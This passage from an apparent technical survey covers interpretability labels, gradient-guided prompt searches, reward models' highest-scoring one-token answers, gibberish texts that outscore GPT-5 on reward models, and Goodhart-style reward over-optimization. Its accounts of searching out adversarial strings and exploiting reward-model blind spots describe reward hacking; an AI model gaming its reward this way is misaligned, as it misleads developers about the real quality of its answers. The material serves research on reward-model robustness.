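Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The label may be slightly wrong, or the autoencoder may have learned a direction at a small angle to the right one. To illustrate the last explanation, suppose that bridges and towers have directions at right angles and occur with strengths up to 10, never in the same text, and that the learned readout is tilted 18 degrees from bridges towards towers. A bridge then gives a readout of up to 9.5 and a tower up to 3.1, so the strongest examples are all bridges. But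 if towers are twenty times as common in the text, they cause about 95 percent of activations.

In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher objected similarly to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". The researcher estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10 percent of the feature's activations, and compared using it to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that strength should count, because removing weak activations changes the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Counting activations can give a very different result from adding up their strengths. For example, if 100 tokens about the bridge have an average activation of 10 and 900 other tokens have an average of 0.5, the label covers 10 percent of the activations by number but 69 percent by total strength.

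Which measure matters depends on how the feature is used. Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence about what the feature does when it is very active, but little evidence about its weak activations. An alarm that goes off whenever a feature is active depends on those weak activations too. The forum post gives the example of shutting down an AI when its "code error" feature fires too much. A low threshold would often cause false alarms, while a high one would miss real errors.

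Templeton and colleagues wrote their own inputs to test their label for that code-error feature. They first saw the feature respond to a misspelled variable name in a Python program, a result that fit several labels. The feature responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It did respond to division by zero, which involves no misspelling, so it was not limited to misspellings in code.

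### Recent work on where labels fail

More recent methods try to explain weaker activations too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares texts from the lower edge, the middle and the upper edge of a unit's activations for a concept. For one unit associated mainly with science and technology, texts near the lower edge also touched on sport. In the units most relevant to a concept, different concepts occupied fairly separate ranges of activation, so it makes sense to label each range. In the least relevant units, the ranges overlapped heavily, so activation strength is little help in telling which concept is present. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to explain units with several meanings.

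A label can also fail when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies this in autoencoders that compute a score for every feature, keep the k highest for a fixed k, and set the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the k. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on other features' scores as well as its own. If a feature scores 2.00 and the cutoff is 1.99, a paraphrase that raises another feature's score from 1.98 to 2.01 can switch the first feature off without changing its score. Top examples usually score far above the cutoff, so they don't reveal this sensitivity to wording.

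*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* calls a feature brittle if it looks coherent on its top examples but fails to activate on paraphrases of them. Brittleness is common among features that people find easy to interpret, and on average it increases with autoencoder size. But a feature can also fail a paraphrase test only because its label is wrong. If it responds to a particular word or grammatical form, it should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word or form.

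### Searching for a prompt

The strongest natural examples depend on the dataset, so it would be useful to search all possible text instead. Gradient ascent doesn't directly apply to text because it makes small changes to the input, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A search can instead smoothly adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. But the result generally matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation. Trying every prompt is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

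Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a method from attacks on chatbots, a kind of token search that researchers also run on reward models. It uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. Their search looks for the prompt t that maximizes

f(t) − λ·S(t),

where f is the activation and S is the average surprise of the tokens, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. This is the penalty on unlikely inputs from the linear example, with a language model in place of the Gaussian distribution. The right λ differs from feature to feature, so they search with eight values at once:

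1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient and list the 512 most promising replacements at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the list.
4. Run the model on all the variants, and for each λ keep the variant with the best total.
5. Repeat 300 times, discarding all but one prompt every 30 rounds so that the search doesn't get stuck.

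The resulting prompts range from fluent text with modest activation to near-gibberish with high activation. The table shows three of these prompts for one unit in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, and is typically about 40 for natural passages of this length.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 |
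| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 94 |
| UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.62 | 7,854 |

The last step raises the activation by a fifth and multiplies the prompt's perplexity by about 84. The garbled prompt still includes the names of two American television networks, so the loss of fluency did not remove the theme.

Thompson and colleagues examined one unit in more detail, with 60 separate searches. It responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and also to misspellings such as "exmaple", which are too rare to find without scanning a great deal of text. Prompts that combine two triggers, such as "ie example, if", also activate it strongly. At a typical level of fluency, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the strongest passages in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The combined prompts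 suggest that the unit adds up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to learn from text where people use one phrase at a time.

But these prompts show only what activates the unit most strongly. Thompson and colleagues note that many unrelated prompts bring it to activations of up to 5, and that it responds mainly to phrases about examples only above 5. Citing Bolukbasi and colleagues, they warn that the prompts with the highest activations can mislead when they don't represent a unit's usual behavior. For a unit in an earlier layer, even the prompts with the highest activations had no single theme.

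The searches were also unreliable. For the "example" unit, the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending only on the random start. Along random directions, a search that accepted only reasonably fluent prompts did slightly worse than scanning 100 million tokens of existing text. The search's clearest advantage was finding prompts that people would hardly ever write.

### A search with a known answer

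When a search returns gibberish, it is usually unclear whether the model responds most strongly to gibberish or the search missed a better prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies a case in which the best prompt is known in advance. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard demonstration, a "teacher" model is given a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes it as loving cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too.

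Hu and colleagues did not search the trained student. They took the original model, left its weights frozen and looked for the system prompt that makes the teacher's number sequences most probable. The quantity to minimize is the loss, the average negative log probability of the data. For a prompt s, and with unlimited data from the teacher's prompt s*, it equals

loss(s) = H + KL(model with s* ‖ model with s),

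where H is the teacher's own unpredictability and does not depend on s. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when s = s*. So no prompt can beat the teacher's, and under mild conditions no other prompt can equal it. The true optimum is a readable text about loving cats.

They made datasets for four animals with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran each search five times per animal. One search swapped tokens using gradients, as just described but without a penalty for surprise, and another added that penalty. Their own method first optimizes a "soft prompt", a list of 128 embeddings that need not match any tokens. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, so that the model puts the soft prompt into words. Because the model often gives a generic answer, the method builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions with the lowest loss.

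| System prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal | How often the model then chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| Token search | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Token search with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Soft prompt put into words | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |

For the cat data, the token search returned a string that begins "-as fungal NK Willow schoolTake intelligence". The soft prompt produced a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method, which also has the model describe a soft prompt in words, named the animal in 17 of 20 runs.

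The readable prompts had a lower loss than the word fragments, so the fragments were not the model's real optimum. The fooling images, by contrast, often scored as high as natural photographs or higher. The fragments still closed 47 percent of the gap in loss between no prompt and the teacher's prompt, but they hardly changed the model's choice of animal. A prompt can therefore score well and have almost nothing in common with the best one.

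The fluency penalty made the text more natural but eliminated nearly all of the improvement in loss, and the animal still did not appear. Searching freely among embeddings and then having the model translate the result did work, although the translation can add content of its own. In a related experiment on data selected to encourage flattery, one recovered prompt included a digression about carbohydrates. Random preference data almost always led to generic prompts, so the method is unlikely to be inventing traits. The experiment was also designed to have a readable optimum, because a readable prompt generated the data, and an arbitrary feature inside a model may not have one.

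Even a perfect search for the maximizing input would not fully solve the labeling problem. For the tilted readout with bridges and towers, the best input would contain both at full strength and reach 12.6, compared with 9.5 for a bridge alone. This would reveal the contribution of towers, which the strongest natural examples do not show. But it would not show whether a readout of 2 usually means a bridge or a tower, because that depends on how common each is in ordinary text. Answering that question requires a sample of texts with readouts around 2.

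## The highest-scoring answers of language reward models

A search for the prompt that most activates a feature can miss the best prompt, because there are too many to try. Reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers, avoid this problem when answers are limited to one token, because a computer can score and rank every possible answer to find the exact maximum. The score is also meant to be high for answers that people prefer, so a reader can judge whether the highest-scoring answers are good ones.

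### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The training data for a reward model consist of questions with two answers each, one of which a person or another AI model has marked as better. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a single number, the score r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard link between scores and choices, called the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

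P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B).

This is the logistic function from the example of cats and dogs, applied to a difference in scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 percent and a lead of 3 makes it 95 percent. For each pair, the training loss is −log P, where A is the better answer. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the better answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on training.

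Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that each model also has its own scale, so raw scores from different models can't be compared.

Whatever the two answers have in common also cancels out of the formula. If both answers in every pair are readable, readability cancels, as the number of legs did for cats and dogs, so the pairs do not directly train the network to score readable text above unreadable text. The network may do so anyway, because it starts from a language model that has learned a great deal about ordinary text, but the loss does not guarantee it.

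### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten open reward models to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the ten came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks reward models by how well they pick the better of two answers. Some were based on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, and the rest on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have about 128,000. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, emoji, pieces of code and control markers.

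"LOVE", in capitals, came first on seven of the ten models, and "Love" came first on an eighth. The other two put "LIFE" and "freedom" first. The search mostly returned sensible words, although nothing in it favored them. An unconstrained search over pixels, by contrast, tends to return static. The size of the search space probably explains much of this difference, because a pixel search can add up thousands of tiny effects and a search over single tokens cannot.

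The lists differ between two small models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. For GRM-Gemma-2B, which is based on Gemma, the words after "LOVE" include "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" and "hope". The writer John Koenig invented "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. For GRM-Llama-3B, which is based on Llama, "freedom" ranks first, and "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" also rank high.

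The scores separate good answers from bad ones sharply but hardly distinguish among the good ones, so the exact winner matters less than these lists suggest. On GRM-Llama-3B, "freedom" leads "LOVE" by only 0.11, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 53 percent chance that a judge would prefer "freedom". On GRM-Gemma-2B, "LOVE" scores 4.56 and "miracle", about twenty places further down, scores 3.86, which gives "LOVE" a 67 percent chance of being preferred. The average token on that model scores about −5.3, seven standard deviations below "LOVE".

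Some high scores are plainly mistakes. One Llama-based model ranked the end-of-text control marker second, with several pieces of program code not far behind. Christian and colleagues also asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", so the ranking for "worst" was not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". A high score can therefore mean that a word suits the question, or that it is a safe reply to almost any question.

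Frequent words also tended to score higher, on eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern for the two positive questions. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is, the effect appeared on five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst", where positive words have no advantage. They suspect that the preference for frequent words comes from the underlying language models, which learn to predict common words.

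### Comparison with human rankings

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices. The researchers had the reward models score the site's roughly 7,500 items as answers to a similar question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

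They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means two models agree on about 78 percent of pairs and a model agrees with the human ranking on about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

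The users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the models was 320. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another. The figure of 0.29 is only weak evidence that the models are wrong, because the site's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they weren't asked what is greatest. The figure of 0.55 doesn't have these problems, because all ten models scored the same items for the same question, and developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

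The lowest-scoring answers are more troubling. GRM-Gemma-2B's include words for murder and sexual violence, slurs, and an ordinary word for Black people. GRM-Llama-3B's are mostly program code, but "homosexuals" has the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary. On EloEverything, users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591.

A group's name is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing, so a low score alone doesn't show prejudice. But that oddness doesn't explain why such names score lower than random pieces of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names occur mostly in rejected answers in the training data, because examples of harmful text often mention these groups. Two details support this. In searches for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" turned up for both the greatest thing and the worst thing. A model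 that merely rated the group badly should give the word a high score as an answer to the question about the worst thing. Another model placed both "Democrats" and "Republicans" near the bottom, next to words for terrorism. In both cases, the mere mention of a sensitive subject seems to lower the score.

If that is right, a model's scores for single names should be a poor guide to how it ranks full sentences about the same groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined five strong reward models, two of which Christian and colleagues had also searched. They paired sentences that continued a text with a stereotype with sentences that continued it with the opposite. The leading models favored the sentence against the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotyped one for gender and profession. Someone who saw only the bottom of the token lists would probably have predicted the wrong result for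 race. Other tests on natural text do find harm. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

### Where the preferences come from

The difference between "LOVE" and "freedom" could have been specific to one question. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 54 versions of the question and with word lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers "communion" (relationships with others) and includes "love" and "friends". The other covers "agency" (pursuing one's own goals) and includes "success" and "skills".

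Across ten reward models, those based on Gemma ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than those based on Llama did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for a Llama-based model. The top of one list, found by exact search, had therefore suggested a difference that held for many other words and questions, although the test still used one-word answers.

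The same difference appeared in the language models from which developers had built the reward models, even before anyone trained them to chat. To compare two language models directly, the researchers used a result about training with rewards. If training maximizes the reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, the new model satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

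This has the same form as the distribution of images that Zhou and colleagues sampled. Conversely, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one model into the other.

Taken directly, this log ratio is extreme for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

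½(p + q)·(log q − log p).

The weighting is a natural-input constraint, since a token counts only if at least one model might use it. For the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest was a pair of asterisks, which marks bold type, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

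The researchers trained new reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model with identical settings to test whether preference data can remove the gap. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Models from the developer of GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Llama-3B, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still differed markedly. That developer's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences, though the researchers did not test this.

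Reward models may also acquire biases from the preference data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models' scores correlate with how typical a text is of one language model compared with others. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets contain many answers from these model families, so a reward model may learn to recognize a familiar style.

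### Longer answers

There are too many longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided token search like the one used to find prompts that activate a feature. They ran it on GRM-Gemma-2B without penalizing unnatural text.

| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing, in one word | "LOVE" | 4.56 |
| Greatest thing, in one word | "LOVE" between two bold markers | 9.05 |
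| Best thing, any length | A text with "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" | 9.68 |
| Worst thing, any length | A text that ends "This famous response WINS!" | 7.52 |

The longer answers are ungrammatical but still have some meaning. They mix words about love with remarks that the question is subjective, congratulations to the reader and praise for the answer itself. Emoji are common in the high-scoring results. Each of these features could plausibly raise the rating of a real answer a little, and the search combines many of them in one answer, much as the fooling images repeated one element of an object many times.

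Most of the gain, however, came from bold type rather than length. Putting "LOVE" between bold markers added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a 99 percent chance that a judge would prefer the bold version. The long text about love scored only 0.6 higher than the bold word, and for a slightly different question. Bold type seems to have a large effect on this model's scores. The model may have inherited this bias too, since the bold marker was also the biggest difference between the small Gemma chat model and the Llama one.

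These searches used one small reward model and may have missed higher-scoring answers. Still, with the model held fixed, the highest-scoring answer they found became less natural as the search space grew. Fluent text about love might score almost as well, but the searches selected answers only by score.

### Meaningless text and the random baseline

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) went much further from natural language, searching for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens that a reward model would score highly, whether or not anyone could read them. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the original leaderboard. They used 100 ordinary requests and, for comparison, had the reward model score answers from GPT-5 and strings of 2,048 random tokens. They repeated the experiment on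 a related reward model built on Qwen.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Meaningless text, search A | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Meaningless text, search B | 43.78 | 14.81 |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 texts from search B scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. One request asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while the search's text, made up of repeated programming terms, fragments of several languages and punctuation, scored 43.75. Taken literally, the average lead of 26.3 points means a judge would prefer the meaningless text to GPT-5's answer with odds of about 260 billion to one.

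High scores depend on particular patterns that random sampling almost never produces. Random tokens are just as meaningless as the highest-scoring texts and about as long, yet they scored far below GPT-5's answers, and on the Llama-based model none of them beat the GPT-5 answer to the same request. The texts from search B also started low, at an average of −18.15, and their scores rose only as the search improved them. So being meaningless, long or unlike the training data is not enough for a high score.

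Zhang and colleagues conclude that the result is not a trivial effect of unusual inputs, which is right if "trivial" means that any unusual input would produce it. But the patterns are still far outside the training data, and that may be why the model misjudges them so badly. Random inputs can score low even when other unusual inputs score very high. For a linear readout with 10,000 components, an input of fixed length in a random direction typically reaches only about a hundredth of the maximum. A reward model is not linear, but there are more than 10 to the power of 10,000 strings of 2,048 tokens, and the average score over so many strings is weak evidence about the highest score.

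The winning texts also repeat a few fragments many times, whereas uniform random tokens hardly repeat at all. Shuffling the tokens of a winning text would show whether its score depends on their order. Zhang and colleagues did test shorter versions of the texts from search A. Texts cut to seven eighths of their length averaged about 7, while the full texts averaged more than 30. This suggests that the high score does not come from any short fragment early in the text.

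### A gap that ordinary tests don't reveal

The Llama-based target was carefully trained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers collected 40 million pairs of answers and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, and language models labeled far more, using the human examples as a guide. In the early rounds, the developers looked for pairs that the current reward model ranked wrongly and added similar pairs to its training. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks.

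This procedure finds weak spots only among answers that already exist in the data. If nobody has collected a text like the winning strings, no pair can train the model to score it below a readable story. The benchmarks have the same limit, since they also consist largely of answers that someone might give, so a model can score high on them and still make enormous errors elsewhere. More pairs of readable answers would not necessarily help, because readability cancels out when both answers have it.

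The meaningless texts are almost no guide to how the same model ranks ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues tested that model and four others on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with an expression of doubt. Several of the newer models also penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for length. As a result, they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

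The researchers also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. The Skywork model then preferred the user's wrong answer 31 percent of the time. Neither the strings of repeated code nor the one-word lists reveal these errors, although the lists did point to a real difference between model families.

Which kind of error matters more depends on how far the answers move from ordinary text. Someone who uses the score to choose among a few fluent answers will mostly encounter the biases that Fein and colleagues measured. A language model trained to maximize the score can produce answers much further from ordinary text, although developers usually limit how far.

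Zhang and colleagues propose adding meaningless texts to the training data as a defense. Pairing such a text with a readable answer would supply a comparison that the training data lacks. But when Nguyen and colleagues tried the same defense against fooling images, it either failed or taught the classifier to spot one style of image. A reward model could likewise learn to reject repeated code in several languages and still give a high score to a new kind of meaningless text.

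## Training against a reward model: when the score and the goal part

A direct search over tokens produced the meaningless strings that outscored GPT-5's answers. Developers instead start from a language model that already writes fluent answers and train it to write answers that the reward model scores higher. As the score rises, the answers usually get better for a while and then get worse. Researchers call the decline over-optimization. Since 2022 they have measured when it begins, what delays it, and how much it helps to keep the model close to its starting point.

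### Two ways to raise a score

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model stays the same throughout. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model, which researchers call a policy in this setting. After the reward model scores the policy's answers, an algorithm adjusts the policy's connection strengths so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This process repeats thousands of times.

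Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the original model's. KL divergence measures how far:

KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all answers x,

where Q(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and P(x) its probability now. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that drops half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

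For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the distance. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for choosing among 4 answers, 4.0 nats for 148, and 10.0 nats for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same answer doesn't move at all, however large n is.

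Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers usually add one. Instead of the average score alone, they maximize

average score − λ·KL,

where λ is the price of each nat. This KL penalty is a natural-input constraint like those on image searches, with the original language model deciding what counts as natural.

### Three ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it.

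A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. If the measure is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise, and both have mean zero, the expected true value at a score of m is

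m·Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, a score of 4 gives an expected true value of only 2, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value.

An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the relation between its reading and wind damage changes.

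In an adversarial effect, another agent with its own goals breaks the relation between the measure and the goal. In a possibly untrue story, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal effects, in which someone acts directly on the measure, as when a teacher changes the grades.

### Measuring the decline

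Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and having people judge them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the score that the large one gave its answers.

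Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The true score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they erode. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by testing which ones fit the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

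For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 in best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = 2, where its slope a − 2bd is zero.

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With these constants, picking the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking the best of 4.

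Larger reward models had a smaller b. In the illustration, halving b would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height, and best-of-n would need 24 million answers to reach the new peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL.

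Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the score being optimized. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training earlier, although they suspect that this result depends on their settings.

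The curves are averages over many questions, and the true score for a single question changes less smoothly. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. Among 100, the highest-scoring answer described a tornado and had a true score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a true score of 0.55. The tornado answer is wrong but readable, so over-optimization can begin long before the text becomes gibberish.

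Gao and colleagues attribute the lost early gains mainly to regressional effects and the later decline to extremal ones. Regressional effects with Gaussian noise can't explain a decline, because the true value then always rises with the score. They considered their models too weak for adversarial effects and warned that the formulas may break down for more capable models. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

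The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference pairs alone, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

A decline doesn't require unusual inputs either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest of n Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2·log n), so the wrong answers catch up at

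n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)).

If right answers' scores average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 90. With one answer of each kind, the right one scores higher 80 percent of the time, but with thousands of each, the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong.

### What the KL penalty does to a linear score

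If training with a KL penalty succeeds completely, it multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/λ) and normalizes the result. Christian and colleagues used this distribution to compare Gemma with Llama. Suppose the original outputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, and the score is w·x. Up to a constant, the log of the new density is then the quantity that the penalized search in the linear example maximized, divided by λ (called k there). The new distribution is therefore Gaussian with the same covariance, centered on the point that search returned, Cw/λ. So training with the penalty moves the average output along Cw, the direction of the typical activating input, rather than along w.

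Penalized training raises both the score and the true goal whenever the two are positively correlated in the original outputs. If the goal is another linear quantity v·x, training changes its average by vᵀCw/λ, which is the covariance of goal and score among the original outputs, divided by λ. An unconstrained search along w can raise the score while lowering the goal, even when the two are positively correlated. In the two-channel example, let the score be x₁ − x₂ and the true goal x₁ + 2x₂, which have a correlation of 0.11. The search reaches points such as (3, −3), where the score is 6 and the goal is −3. Penalized training with λ = 0.5 moves the average output to (2, 0), where both are 2.

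That move is a KL divergence of 2 nats. In general, the average score rises by σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the original scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the same expression as an upper limit on what any policy can gain when true rewards are Gaussian. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. At 4 nats, which corresponds to n = 148, the limit is 2.8 standard deviations and best-of-n gains an average of 2.6.

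### When the penalty fails

The Gaussian assumption matters here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). It proves that some policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL.

Suppose the original model's outputs score t or more with probability t⁻³. A new policy behaves like the original 99.9 percent of the time and produces outputs that score at least 1,000,000 the rest of the time.

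1. Under the original model, such outputs have probability q = (10⁶)⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁸.
2. Under the new policy, they have probability p = 0.001.
3. The average score rises by about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, or somewhat more.
4. The KL is p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is 0.0345 − 0.001, or about 0.03 nats.

The gain in average score grows in proportion to t, but the KL divergence needed to reach such rare outputs grows only with the logarithm of t. If the policy instead moves one output in a million to scores of at least a billion, the average again rises by 1,000, with a divergence of only 0.00005 nats.

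With Gaussian tails, this is impossible. The probability of a score of t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so moving 0.1 percent of outputs to a million standard deviations would require about 500 million nats. By the formula above, 0.03 nats can raise the average score by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

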